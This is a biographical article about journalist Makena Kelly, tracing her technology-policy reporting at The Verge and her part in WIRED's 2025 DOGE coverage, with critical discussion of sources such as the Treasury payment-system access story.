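# Makena Kelly: from technology policy at The Verge to politics at WIRED

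## Education, first jobs and the move to WIRED

Makena Kelly is an American journalist who covers the overlap of technology and politics. She has written about how Congress tries to regulate technology companies, how candidates campaign online and, since early 2025, what Elon Musk's recruits did inside the US government. She worked for about five years at The Verge, Vox Media's technology news site, before joining the magazine WIRED in November 2023. Readers outside the technology press probably know her best for her 2025 reporting with WIRED colleagues on the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting and technology operation.

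Kelly graduated from Nebraska Wesleyan University, a private university in Lincoln, according to the business journalism website Talking Biz News (2023). Accounts of what she studied differ. An unofficial copy of her old staff page, The Verge's *Makena Kelly*, lists a Bachelor of Arts in English. Nieman Storyboard's *Wired’s Makena Kelly on Elon Musk, DOGE, and breaking news narratives*, a podcast interview from spring 2025, mentions in its introduction her career in journalism "after studying theater in college". Both could be right if she majored in one subject and took many classes in the other. Neither account mentions any training in computing or public policy.

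Her first reporting jobs were internships. She reported breaking news about local crime and politics at the Lincoln Journal Star, the city's daily newspaper. She was also an editorial intern at CQ Roll Call, a Washington publisher that follows Congress, where she covered hearings live. Bloomberg CityLab's *Makena Kelly*, a speaker biography from her years at The Verge, lists both jobs without dates. It puts CQ Roll Call first, and such lists usually start with the latest job, so she probably worked in Lincoln before Washington. Kelly dates her time at CQ Roll Call to 2017.

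### Net neutrality and an empty beat

Kelly told Nieman Storyboard that at CQ Roll Call in Washington, "I had no idea what I wanted to do." She gradually realized that the newsroom had no technology reporter, and she "just slid into" the role. The timing helped because the first Trump administration had just taken office and wanted to undo federal net neutrality rules, a subject she already knew.

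Net neutrality is the principle that an internet service provider should treat all traffic on its network alike. Under the rules in force in early 2017, a provider could not block a lawful website, slow it down, or take money to carry one company's traffic ahead of another's. The worry behind the rules was that providers could favor their own services. For example, a cable company that sells both television and broadband has a reason to make a rival's video service run badly. Small firms also feared that large ones would pay for faster delivery and leave them with slower service. On the eve of the vote to repeal the rules, a senator who supported them warned of "a two-tiered internet" in a speech available on GovInfo, the federal document archive.

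Opponents of the rules mostly objected to their legal basis. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and cable companies, has much more power over "telecommunications" services than over other kinds of online business. In 2015 it classified broadband providers as telecommunications services so that its neutrality rules would stand up in court. The providers and most Republicans saw this as telephone-era utility regulation and argued that it would discourage companies from building networks. Mignon Clyburn, a Democratic commissioner, dismissed that argument as a "hollow theory of trickle-down internet economics" in a statement quoted in Hill's *FCC votes to start net neutrality rollback*.

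The dispute over net neutrality was already some years old in 2014, which Kelly speaks of as the year of the "original" fight. The American Civil Liberties Union had called for enforceable neutrality principles before Congress in 2008 and backed an FCC rulemaking in 2010. But the argument reached a large public in 2014. A federal appeals court threw out most of the 2010 rules that January, the FCC spent the rest of the year deciding what should replace them, and ordinary internet users sent in millions of comments. Kelly followed all this as what she calls "an incredibly online teenager".

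Three years later, the FCC took up net neutrality again, this time with a Republican majority. Trump made Ajit Pai, a Republican commissioner who had voted against net neutrality, the chairman. With two of the five seats empty, Pai and the other Republican outvoted Clyburn, the only Democrat, to begin the repeal. Trump then nominated one Republican and one Democrat for the vacant seats because the law allows no party more than three, according to Duquesne University School of Law's *FCC Repeals Net Neutrality, But Repeal Remains in Limbo*. A Senate committee held a hearing on the nominations on July 19, 2017, the sort of event that CQ Roll Call had its interns cover. The commission repealed the rules that December.

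A reporter who had followed the 2014 round had a head start on this one, because the arguments had barely changed. The comments the ACLU (2017) sent to the FCC that July drew partly on its earlier submissions, citing its 2014 comment and the brief it had filed jointly with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, when the 2015 rules went to court. "I know this one policy debate very well," Kelly remembers thinking.

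Kelly now tells young journalists that "you need to go where you're needed," advice that comes out of this episode. It is sensible, but she also benefited from what she already knew. Any intern could have taken the empty beat, but Kelly could use it straight away because she had spent her teens, with no career in mind, absorbing a policy fight that most political reporters would have had to learn from scratch. The account is her own, told some eight years later, and may be tidier than the events were. It fits the biographies, which describe her at CQ Roll Call as an intern covering hearings and never give her the title of technology reporter.

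### The Verge

The copy of her staff page gives 2018 as the year Kelly joined The Verge. A separate record points the same way. The Benton Institute, a nonprofit that follows communications policy, keeps a digest of her articles, Benton Institute's *Makena Kelly*, and the oldest entries on the page concern Facebook and the midterm elections of November 2018. (Kelly has also said that she "had just graduated college" at the time of the 2020 primaries. She must have meant it loosely, since by then she had been at The Verge for more than a year.)

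Kelly kept covering net neutrality after she changed jobs. One of her early articles in the Benton Institute's digest covers a study of "zero-rating", the practice by which a mobile carrier lets customers use certain apps without counting the data against their monthly limit. Customers tend to like it, but it favors the apps that the carrier picks. The study, by the digital-rights group Epicenter.works, compared European Union countries and found that wireless data became about 10 percent cheaper within a year in those that banned the practice, while prices rose over time where regulators allowed it. The comparison cannot rule out other differences between the countries, but it let a reporter explain an abstract principle in terms of phone bills.

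At The Verge, she was a policy reporter and later a politics reporter, and she wrote the site's Hill Report, which covered Congress and technology. She stayed until November 2023.

### WIRED's politics desk

WIRED hired Kelly as a senior writer for a politics team that barely existed yet, and she started on November 27, 2023. Katie Drummond, who had become the magazine's global editorial director that August, had told her staff about the team earlier in the month. The note she sent them reached Axios' *Wired to launch politics vertical ahead of 2024 election*, which called the plan her first major move in the job. ("Vertical" is publishing jargon for a section with its own subject and staff.)

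The desk was small, with four full-time writers, an editor and some freelancers, and newsletters were planned. Its editor, Leah Feiger, had worked with Drummond at Vice, the youth-oriented media company where Drummond had run news and entertainment. Two of the writers had also been at Vice. William Turton came from Bloomberg, where he covered cybersecurity, to write about how political figures use the internet to shape campaigns. David Gilbert had joined WIRED in September. Drummond promised one more reporter "in weeks to come", and this may well have been Kelly, who started before the end of the month. She had not worked at Vice, but had spent five years reporting on Congress and the technology companies.

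Drummond wanted the desk in place for the 2024 election. In her note, she predicted "the most purely digital, and psychologically manipulative, election season yet", and gave the team the job of explaining the campaign to WIRED's readers around the world and breaking news about it. Online disinformation and new generative AI tools were the obvious worries at the time. Axios pointed out that the magazine had covered politics before, hiring the journalist John Heilemann in the 1990s to follow the 1996 election for a feature called Netizen, and later reporting heavily on online privacy and national security. A standing team with its own editor was a larger commitment. Drummond also had experience in the area, having covered defense and technology as a reporter for WIRED in 2011 and 2012.

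WIRED's election desk got its biggest story after the election, when Musk's people began moving into federal agencies in January 2025. Drummond and Feiger helped organize the coverage, and Kelly shared a byline with eight others on the magazine's long account of it that March, "Inside Elon Musk's Digital Coup".

Kelly's latest title on record is senior writer. The Nation's podcast page *How DOGE Is Remaking the US Government* (2025) introduced her that way in February 2025 and noted that she also produced Politics Lab, WIRED's weekly politics newsletter. Nieman Storyboard used the same title that spring, as does Democracy Now!'s undated guest page, *Makena Kelly*. KQED's *Trump’s First 100 Days*, a public radio discussion from around the same time, listed her as a politics reporter, which looks like a description of her beat rather than a different job. She was still publishing that autumn,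 as the newest entry in RealClearInvestigations' archive of her articles, *Makena Kelly*, is dated October 22, 2025. These sources are solid evidence for 2025 but weak evidence for the end of 2026, because she could have changed title or employer by then.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

DOGE was never legally a department, since only Congress can create one. On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed an executive order that created it by renaming an existing White House technology unit. Musk led it in its first months, though an early plan had paired him with Vivek Ramaswamy, a businessman and former presidential candidate. DOGE usually placed one or two people inside an agency to look for things to cut. Many of these recruits were very young and came from Musk's companies or other software firms, and few had any government experience, as the New York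 Times reporter David Fahrenthold explained in WBUR's *DOGE didn't save taxpayers $1 trillion, after all* (2026). At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, one recruit searched the contracts for words he took as signs of waste, such as "consulting", and listed hundreds to cancel. The department's leaders agreed, but reversed the order about four hours later, after staff warned that it would shut down cancer research and leave hospital linen unwashed. Old records listed many ordinary services, including cleaning and the reading of radiology scans, as consulting.

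Musk promised during the 2024 campaign to cut $2 trillion from a federal budget of about $7 trillion, and later halved the target. Even the lower figure was far out of reach, because Trump had ruled out cuts to the military and Social Security, and nobody can cut the interest on the national debt. DOGE's website still claimed $215 billion in savings in January 2026. Fahrenthold and his colleagues checked the 13 largest items on its list of cancellations and found that all were wrong. An earlier version of the list had credited DOGE with saving $8 billion on an immigration-enforcement contract worth $8 million. Elsewhere DOGE had lowered a contract's ceiling, the most the government could ever pay under it, and counted the difference as savings although no one had expected to spend the money. An Associated Press story of August 7, 2026, listed on Fortune's *Kevin Freking* page, described another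 error, $1.7 billion in claimed savings from a contract that DOGE had never canceled. Fahrenthold concluded that DOGE did not cut "a dollar of federal spending", because total spending rose that year. That goes a little further than his evidence, since some cancellations were real and the total could have grown for other reasons, but by any count the savings fell far short of Musk's promise.

DOGE's effect on the government went well beyond the budget. KQED's summary of the first 100 days emphasized that Trump had also given DOGE the power to fire federal workers without cause and to access the confidential information of millions of Americans. DOGE disclosed very little about how it used these powers. Fahrenthold recalled that Musk talked about transparency, but DOGE would not even release its employees' names, so reporters had to find out for themselves who they were and which systems they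 had entered.

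## Covering Congress and campaigns on the internet

Kelly found her niche in political reporting in 2020, during the pandemic. A reporter assigned to a presidential candidate normally travels with the campaign, hears much the same speech in every town and talks to aides between stops. That March, the candidates called off their rallies and tried to reach voters by video. Kelly told Nieman Storyboard that she decided to do the campaign reporter's job anyway, but "instead of being on some candidate's bus" she would follow the candidates online.

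Her example is Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator who finished second to Joe Biden in that year's Democratic primaries. If Sanders went live on Twitch after a debate, Kelly watched. Twitch is Amazon's live-streaming site, best known for streams of people playing video games. Viewers type comments beside the video, and the person on screen can answer within seconds. A campaign can use it to keep the attention of supporters who have just seen the debate, ask them for money and give its own account of the evening without going through a television network. Kelly wanted to know "how that worked, how that operated, what was the strategy behind it". Learning the strategy took reporting, because only the staff could explain what they hoped to get from the stream.

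Many campaign staff were happy to explain their online work to Kelly, who says the beat "led to a lot of scoops" because young campaign workers were trying to get their candidates to pay attention to it. A junior staffer who cannot interest a senior adviser in a Twitch channel has a good reason to talk to a technology site, because an article shows the adviser that somebody noticed. Kelly was also easy to talk to about the subject because she had grown up with it. She calls herself "a very OG YouTube girl", meaning that she watched from early on.

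The stories warrant some caution because people who run a candidate's streams want the streams to matter. The 2020 primaries gave little evidence that streams decided votes. Sanders had a much larger online following than Biden but lost to him. Biden had taken the lead by Super Tuesday, March 3, ten days before his first virtual town hall, where the sound was garbled.

Kelly's account also blurs the timing a little. She remembers lockdowns keeping "all these Democrats who were in the primaries" off the road, but by the middle of March the contest was nearly a two-man race with one debate left. She was probably already watching candidates' streams before the pandemic, and much of this coverage probably dates from the general election campaign that followed.

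Kelly's speaker biography at Bloomberg CityLab credits her with reporting on the emergence of a "fandom" style of American politics, in which supporters treat politicians the way fans treat a singer or a television series. They make their own videos, jokes and artwork, and defend their favorite against rivals. A well-known example is the "Markeyverse", a loose network of mostly young people who made memes about Ed Markey, a Massachusetts senator in his seventies, and helped him beat a younger challenger from the Kennedy family in 2020. Such fans are unpaid and reach people who ignore campaign advertising. They can also turn on a politician who disappoints them, as many of Markey's did in spring 2021 over his statement on the fighting between Israel and Hamas.

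### Nextdoor's "Karen problem"

Of Kelly's articles for The Verge, the one that left the clearest trace elsewhere had nothing to do with candidates. It was about Nextdoor, a social network that groups people by where they live. Users mostly ask about lost cats and babysitters, but some post warnings about "suspicious" people who turn out to be their Black neighbors. Kelly's subject in June 2020, as protests over the police killing of George Floyd spread across the country, was what her biography calls "Nextdoor's Karen problem". ("Karen" is slang for an entitled and often racist middle-aged white woman.)

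Black users around the country told The Verge that they did not feel safe on Nextdoor, according to *Nextdoor Users Say the Platform Has a Racism Problem*, InsideHook's summary of the Verge article. One described being "always terrified" there. They complained about racist posts and about moderation that silenced Black users while their white neighbors went on posting.

The moderation complaint was probably the more important one, because it came from Nextdoor's reliance on local volunteers to decide which posts stay up. These volunteers have opinions about their neighbors' arguments, and perhaps about the neighbors themselves. Morris (2020), in *Nextdoor’s CEO wants to do for community what Jane Fonda did*, supports what Kelly's sources described, noting that some moderators had deleted Black Lives Matter content that summer.

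One of The Verge's interviewees, a Nextdoor user named Kalkidan, reappeared ten months later at the start of a public radio segment, WUSF's *Can Nextdoor Solve Its Racism Problem?* (2021). Her case shows why racism feels different on Nextdoor than on Facebook or Twitter. She knew the names and street addresses of the people in her feed and met them at the grocery store and school events, so a racist post there was harder to leave behind than a stranger's on Twitter.

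By the time of the broadcast, Nextdoor had started using software that might stop people from posting something racist, and was training its moderators. KUNC, another station that carried the segment, reported that some people doubted this would be enough. The software deals with the wording of new posts, so it can't stop a moderator from taking down a legitimate one. Training might help with that, but the moderators would still be neighbors of the people whose posts they review.

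Interviews like these cannot show how common the experience was across Nextdoor's thousands of neighborhoods, but they revealed a design fault that a count of offensive posts would have missed. Kelly's biography also lists an appearance on *1A*, NPR's daily talk show, and this story may well have been the reason.

### The Hill Report

At The Verge, Kelly regularly covered Congress's work on technology companies in the Hill Report. In those years Congress held many hearings about the companies but passed very few laws. Her biography highlights her coverage of Facebook's hearings. Members of both parties wanted to regulate the company, but a law that satisfied one party would have made the other's complaint worse. Democrats mostly complained that Facebook left up too much false or hateful material, while Republicans complained that it took down too much conservative speech.

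The format made agreement harder still, because each member gets about five minutes, which is enough for a clip but rarely for a second question. Fortune (2023) described the hunt for a "partisan zinger TV moment" as a persistent problem of technology hearings. Its example was the 2021 testimony of Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had copied thousands of internal documents. Haugen told senators that the company's own research had found Instagram harmful to some teenage girls. Her testimony is an odd example, because both parties mostly used their time to get her to say more.

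The hearing Kelly covered also led to a bill. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, the Democrat and the Republican who ran it, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act a few months later. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable steps against certain harms to minors, such as the promotion of eating disorders. Critics, including civil liberties groups, feared that companies would hide lawful material from teenagers as a precaution, for instance about sexuality. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in late July 2023, while Kelly was still on the beat, together with an update of the existing law on children's data, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. By then, Arkansas, Utah and several other states had passed laws of their own, and NetChoice, a lobbying group for the large technology companies, was challenging some of them in court.

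The Senate passed the children's bill by a wide margin in 2024, but the House never voted on it, so it had to start again. The same committee approved it again on August 5, 2026, this time unanimously and five weeks after the House passed its own bill, Brookings reported. A reporter who started on this story with Haugen's testimony would have been following it for nearly five years without seeing a bill become law.

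### A vacant seat at the FCC

Nominations could stall just as badly. In October 2021, Biden nominated Gigi Sohn to the fifth seat on the FCC. The commission had two Democrats and two Republicans, so it could not pass anything that divided the parties, such as restoring net neutrality. Sohn had run Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on communications policy, for twelve years and then advised the FCC chairman who wrote the 2015 net neutrality rules, according to CommLawBlog (2023).

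Democrats controlled the Senate, so it was puzzling that they did not confirm Gigi Sohn. About a year into the delay, The Verge published a long article that tried to find out why. According to Community Networks' *On The Verge of Solving the Gigi Sohn Mystery*, the site approached Sohn, the Democratic senators Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, Fox News, the cable company Comcast and the Fraternal Order of Police, a police union. The story was on Kelly's beat, though a colleague may have written it.

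Comcast had an obvious business interest in who regulated broadband. Sohn had publicly criticized Fox News, and the police union objected to things she had posted or endorsed on social media about policing. In a Senate split fifty-fifty, the opposition needed only one Democrat to hesitate. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) reported that Sohn had expected criticism of her views on internet access and competition but instead became the target of an aggressive campaign.

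Sohn withdrew on March 7, 2023, after sixteen months and a second nomination. In *Statement of Gigi Sohn*, she blamed "legions of cable and media industry lobbyists" and political groups that hide their donors. She was not a neutral judge of her defeat, and a few moderate Democrats may have had doubts about her regardless of any lobbying by Comcast. But the companies that disliked her views did not need to win the argument about them. An empty seat kept the FCC deadlocked, which served them nearly as well as a friendly commissioner would have.

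### AI behind closed doors

In Kelly's last months at The Verge, the main technology story in Congress was artificial intelligence. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and few senators felt they understood AI well enough to write a law. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, thought ordinary hearings would be too slow. He worked with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young to organize private discussions called the AI Insight Forums. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer emphasized that senators had come "from across the political spectrum".

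The first forum, in September 2023, brought Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives together with union leaders and civil rights advocates. Later forums covered narrower subjects, including jobs, elections and copyright. Schumer held about one forum a month at first, then two in a day, as Axios (2023) reported at the end of October. The 2024 election was approaching, and Biden had just signed an executive order on AI. Schumer called the order a good start but said, "You can't solve this problem without legislation."

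Many people criticized Schumer for keeping out the public and the press, and critics also objected to the guest list. Capps, a participant interviewed by Fortune, defended the closed doors. He thought the senators who came were really trying to learn, with no cameras to perform for, and he saw around 80 congressional staffers taking notes. His defense has some merit, given how the televised hearings had gone. But participants who enjoyed the discussion had less reason to complain than some others. Closed doors also let executives lobby a large part of the Senate at once without the public hearing what they asked for.

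During the 2020 campaign, Kelly could watch every minute of a Sanders stream and then ask the staff about it. Reporters covering the forums, by contrast, had to rely on prepared remarks, written statements and whatever people chose to say as they left.

The forums can only have been a small part of Kelly's work. Six of the nine took place before she moved to WIRED, all within about eight weeks at the end of her five years at The Verge. The forums did not produce the law Schumer wanted. In May 2024, he and his three colleagues published a "roadmap" that asked for much more research money and left Senate committees to write the bills.

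### Politics Lab and Bluesky

Kelly's beat changed little when she joined WIRED. Bloomberg CityLab had described it as the intersection of "tech, politics, and business", while Democracy Now! described her WIRED beat as "politics, power and technology". The small change in wording fits her move from covering companies and their regulators toward covering the people who run campaigns and governments.

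Her weekly newsletter, Politics Lab, continued her interest in how politicians use the internet. The podcast of the same name had episodes on Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and the decline of Twitter, subjects that followed from her 2020 work. Kennedy, who ran for president as an independent until August 2024, found much of his audience on podcasts and among people who distrusted vaccines. Twitter had been where campaigns, officials and political reporters watched one another. Musk bought it in 2022 and renamed it X, and many of its left-leaning users eventually left, so following politics online meant following several separate groups of people.

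One of those crowds gathered on Bluesky, a similar network that grew quickly after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Kelly wrote about it in October 2025, when the Trump administration joined. According to the summary in RealClearInvestigations' archive of her articles, federal agencies began posting there on a Friday and within days dominated a list of Bluesky's most-blocked accounts. Unlike most networks, Bluesky makes blocks public, so outsiders can count them and publish a ranking.

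The ranking shows how much Bluesky's users disliked the new arrivals. It is a poor measure of whether the agencies had failed, because they may have joined to provoke those users. The White House introduced itself with a video of its own "greatest hits", which was unlikely to win over a hostile audience. Anyone with an account could see all of this. Kelly also reported that the agencies had joined "after months of internal discussions", a detail that, as with the Sanders streams, had to come from insiders.

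## How WIRED reported on DOGE

When DOGE's recruits arrived in federal offices in early 2025, people who worked there began writing to WIRED. Katie Drummond, the magazine's top editor, recalled "a flood of tips and information" in *How Big Tech Sets the Agenda in Trump's America*, a New Yorker Radio Hour interview from about six months into Trump's second term. At first WIRED mostly turned the tips into quick news stories, such as who a new engineer was or which computer system he had got into. On March 13 it published "Inside Elon Musk's 'Digital Coup'", an article of about 5,400 words on DOGE's first six weeks. It begins at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, and ends at the Social Security Administration.

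In its prize entry for the article, *Inside Elon Musk’s ‘Digital Coup’* (Online Journalism Awards, 2025), WIRED argued that Musk and DOGE really wanted the data on the government's computers, to help enforce Trump's agenda, although Musk had said that DOGE would modernize the computers. The magazine interviewed more than 150 people, many of them federal workers. Workers who dealt with DOGE are good witnesses to what its staff asked for and took, but they can only guess at the motive. For evidence of the motive, WIRED relied partly on people close to Musk, who described how he talked about DOGE at events such as the Alfalfa Club banquet, an invitation-only dinner in Washington.

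### Nine bylines

Kelly's name is the first of nine on the article. The order isn't alphabetical, so she may have done a large share of the work, but she has never presented the piece as hers. "I had never worked on a story like this before," she told Nieman Storyboard, meaning one with so many people covering events that were still unfolding.

The writers started a shared Google document and added whatever they had not been able to use. Most of them were still filing news stories, and those stories had little room for revealing conversations unrelated to the day's event. About three editors then worked in shifts to arrange the notes into a narrative. The writers then added more material and wrote it up. Kelly calls the process "organized chaos".

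It was a sensible way to write a long article quickly, because the reporters had already done many of the interviews. But an editor arranging someone else's notes didn't hear the conversation and may put a remark where it means something slightly different. Sending the draft back to the writers gave them a chance to catch such mistakes.

The nine came from several parts of the magazine. Zoë Schiffer, who runs WIRED's business coverage, had written a book about Musk's takeover of Twitter, where he also arrived suddenly, fired much of the staff and switched off parts of the system. Drummond paired business reporters, including Schiffer's, with the politics desk, and says this is why so many DOGE stories have several bylines. Leah Feiger, the politics editor, said in the Hillman Foundation's *WIRED wins March Sidney for Agenda-Setting Coverage of DOGE* that the reporting "wouldn't be possible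 without the entire newsroom."

WIRED was also somewhat lucky. Online disinformation was a smaller story in the 2024 campaign than Drummond had expected, and she told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Newsday, that "we had not anticipated that Elon Musk would become the story". But WIRED had covered Musk's companies for years, and during the campaign it had assigned one reporter to cover him as a beat.

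### What Kelly tells her sources

Most of the federal workers who contacted reporters had never done so before. Kelly describes them as "average, everyday workers" who had not expected to talk to the press. She assumes they have no reason to trust her, so she explains the terms before they tell her anything.

The most important term is "on background", which means that a reporter may use what a source says but may describe the source only in general terms. Kelly explains that if someone at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices banks and lenders, tells her something on background, she can attribute it to "a source at the CFPB". This example shows newcomers, who might think "on background" means that nothing will be printed, that the information can be published. Hearing the wording also helps the worker judge the risk of being identified, which is lower when the description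 fits many people than when only three CFPB employees were at the meeting in question.

Kelly talks to sources on Signal, an app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. She thinks reporters rely on it too much. "You will not be safe by default," she warns, because the recipient can take a screenshot and post it. She advises "messaging people defensively", writing each message as if a stranger might read it. When she gave the interview, it was in the news that senior Trump officials had accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, to a Signal chat about a coming attack in Yemen. Goldberg could read the encrypted messages because he was in the chat.

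Kelly says that many of the workers took the risk of speaking because they felt called to by their oath of office, in which federal employees swear to support and defend the Constitution. Drummond also had the impression that people who watched DOGE at work in their agencies "felt like they had to say something". Many also had jobs to lose, and people whose office DOGE is about to close are unlikely to describe it favorably, though that doesn't make their accounts false.

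Kelly says her sources felt they "might be putting themselves in a lot of danger". The experience of Hannah Natanson, who covered the same upheaval for The Washington Post, suggests they had reason to worry. She posted her Signal contact on a Reddit forum for federal workers and woke up to more than 100 message requests, she recalled in Nieman Reports' *A Tip Line, a Crackdown, and a Chilling Effect* (2026). To verify people's identities, she asked for a copy of their government ID, often as a photo that Signal deletes after one viewing. In her notes, she replaced their names with their agencies.

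On January 14, 2026, federal agents searched Natanson's home and took her devices. Prosecutors said they were investigating a contractor who had allegedly leaked classified material. In February, a judge barred the Justice Department from searching the devices directly, and the government appealed. By the spring, Natanson said, her tip line had "completely dried up". Signal protects messages in transit, but it offers much less protection once someone else has the sender's or recipient's phone.

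Other people at WIRED have said little about how they find and handle sources. In *Staring Into the DOGE Abyss With WIRED’s Tim Marchman*, the blogger Lambert reposted an interview in which Marchman, who oversees the magazine's politics coverage, declined to discuss "our reporting tactics". He did say the coverage succeeded because WIRED had told people clearly how to contact it securely, and because its reporters knew enough about computer systems in general to see why a tip about an unfamiliar one might matter.

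### The Treasury story and the court papers

Readers of an article based on anonymous sources cannot check who the sources are or how much they saw. Even published descriptions of the sources for "Digital Coup" differ. WIRED's prize entry mentions "Musk enthusiasts", while the Hillman Foundation's *Inside the DOGE Takeover of the Federal Government* (2026) mentions "Musk insiders", who would be much more likely to know his plans. The best test of such reporting is a story whose subject was later covered by sworn statements or audits, and one from February 2025 is a good example. Kelly did not write it, but its four writers (Vittoria Elliott, Dhruv Mehrotra, Feiger and Marchman) were all her co-authors on "Digital Coup".

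On February 4, 2025, WIRED reported that Marko Elez, a 25-year-old engineer, had direct access to the Treasury systems that pay out Social Security benefits, tax refunds and most other federal money. It said that he could read and change two of the most sensitive systems and had many administrator-level privileges. An administrator can typically change other users' permissions or delete critical files. But a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the Senate Banking Committee's website quotes him as saying that the DOGE team was "on read only" and "can make no changes".

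A week later Joseph Gioeli, a career official at the Treasury bureau that runs the systems, gave a different account under oath. In *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli*, Gioeli (2025) said the bureau gave Elez a monitored laptop on January 28 with copies of the source code for three payment systems. Elez could edit the copies but had no way to put his changes into the live systems. On February 3 he received read-only access to part of the payment data. On February 5 staff connected him to another database, and the next morning they discovered they had accidentally given him permission to change it. They found no sign that he had used the permission or even known about it. Elez resigned the same day, after The Wall Street Journal linked him to racist social media posts.

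So Bessent was wrong that the access was read-only throughout, and if Gioeli is right, WIRED was wrong about most of the technical detail. Elez could change one database for about a day, starting the day after WIRED published its story. The cybersecurity journalist Kim Zetter compared the two accounts in Zero Day's *Court Documents Shed New Light on DOGE Access and Activity at*. She suggested that WIRED's sources may have heard that Elez could edit copies of the code and thought this meant he could change the real systems. She also raised the possibility that the Treasury had always meant to give him write access, and that someone tipped off WIRED before it happened. A misunderstanding seems more likely, because it doesn't require a hidden plan.

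Gioeli was defending his own bureau's decisions in a lawsuit, and his staff had not finished reviewing the logs. Later audits supported much of the concern about Elez's access. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) that one DOGE employee had access to three payment systems. GAO did not name him, but Government Executive (2026) noted that the details match Elez, including the date he resigned. He had never completed the required security training or signed the department's rules for using its systems.

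Elez had also sent unencrypted information about foreign aid payments to the General Services Administration, potentially exposing the personal details of more than 350 people, according to a July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Gioeli had sworn that the logs showed no sign of Elez sharing payment data outside the government. That may still be true, since the GSA is a federal agency, but Gioeli's staff had told Elez that no data could leave the laptop. The Treasury inspector general's audit, *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), was milder but also found weaknesses.

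WIRED's sources were right on the main point, that the Treasury had given a very young DOGE recruit deep access to its payment systems, but they were unreliable on what he could do there. The story still had large effects. Nineteen state attorneys general sued on February 7, after WIRED and another site, Talking Points Memo, had published their reports, and a judge temporarily blocked DOGE's access the next day. Zetter wondered whether the Treasury would even have noticed its mistake with the database if WIRED had not drawn attention to Elez. When the Hillman Foundation gave WIRED a prize more than a year later, it still credited WIRED with revealing "read-and-write access to critical Treasury payment systems". The foundation used the plural "systems" and did not mention the affidavit.

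### Complaints and prizes

Some conservatives objected to WIRED naming DOGE's recruits. The activist Charlie Kirk accused it of "doxxing" them, which means publishing someone's personal information so that others can harass them. Jennifer Grygiel, a communications professor at Syracuse University, told the Associated Press that the accusation was a stretch because the recruits were working for the government. Grygiel's argument is stronger when it comes to names and jobs, because the public can hardly judge the people handling its data without knowing who they are.

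Kirk also complained that WIRED used to celebrate young founders who wanted to change the world. Drummond often hears this complaint, according to a New York Times profile quoted in *How Drummond has remade Wired* (Roush, 2026). Her critics say the magazine has strayed from the optimism about technology it started with in 1993. She replied that anyone who still doesn't see why WIRED covers politics is "either willfully ignorant or a complete idiot."

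She made a better case on the radio, where she argued that the technology industry is now the center of power in the United States, so a magazine about technology has to cover Washington. Her argument is a good answer to the complaint about subject matter, and DOGE is close to a perfect example, but it does less to answer the complaint about tone. Drummond says WIRED isn't part of any resistance to Trump, but its prize entry calls DOGE's staff Musk's "minions".

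The coverage helped WIRED gain 62,500 American subscribers in the first two weeks of February 2025. Megan Greenwell, who interviewed Marchman for the Columbia Journalism Review, cites a New York Times figure of more than 200,000 new subscribers in a year. In *No Fanboys Need Apply*, Greenwell (2026) plainly admires the magazine and contrasts it with technology coverage that "reads like advertorials".

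"Digital Coup" was Apple News's story of the month for March 2025, according to Apple News In Conversation's *Inside Elon Musk’s digital government takeover*, and a finalist in that year's Online Journalism Awards. In 2026, it was one of three WIRED stories nominated together for the National Magazine Award for Public Interest, and the American Society of Magazine Editors (ASME) named Kelly in the nomination (*National Magazine Awards 2026 Nominations Announced*, 2026). That May, ASME (2026) announced that ProPublica had won. Kelly and Elliott are also named in Online Journalism Awards' *How the US Government Remade Itself to Crack Down on Immigration*, a finalist entry for later work. The Hillman Prize went to the WIRED newsroom as a whole.

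The Washington Post won the Pulitzer Prize for Public Service for "piercing the veil of secrecy" around the upheaval and showing what the cuts did to people. One of the winning articles draws on messages and interviews with more than 1,200 current and former federal workers. Many are anonymous, as in WIRED's article, but a good number gave their names. Abby McIlraith, who worked for the federal disaster agency, described taking calls from flood survivors in Texas with 40 seconds after each one to finish her notes. She later signed a public letter of dissent, and the agency put her on leave.

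## Two investigations: Social Security's code and linked government data

About two weeks after "Digital Coup" came out, Kelly published an article on one of the agencies in it, the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits. The SSA's main systems run on COBOL, a programming language released in 1960, and Kelly reported on March 28, 2025, that DOGE planned to move them off it within months. Steve Davis, a longtime Musk associate, was leading the effort, according to a short trade-press summary, PYMNTS's *DOGE Plans to Update Outdated SSA Coding Language*.

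Kelly had already reported for The Verge on how few programmers still knew COBOL in spring 2020, when millions of people lost their jobs in the pandemic and some states struggled to update their old unemployment systems. That reporting probably helped her see why a deadline of a few months was news.

### Sixty million lines

Social Security had more than 60 million lines of COBOL, and more than 65 million people were receiving its payments. The COBOL figure comes from 2016 testimony by the agency's inspector general's office, so the amount still in use in 2025 may have been somewhat different. The agency had wanted to replace much of this code. Its *IT Modernization Plan* (2017) set out a five-year program, and Federal News Network reported that moving from COBOL to a newer language such as Java was a large part of it. COBOL was still running the payments after the five years had passed.

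Spread evenly over five years, 60 million lines comes to about 33,000 lines a day, weekends included. DOGE's exact deadline isn't known, but a six-month schedule would require about 333,000 lines a day. Programmers could not translate that much by hand, so DOGE would probably have needed generative AI, as Kelly pointed out.

AI can write code at that speed, but somebody still has to check that the new programs produce the same payments as the old ones. If one engineer could properly check 2,000 lines a day, which is generous, the five-year schedule would need about 17 engineers doing nothing else, and the six-month schedule would need about 167.

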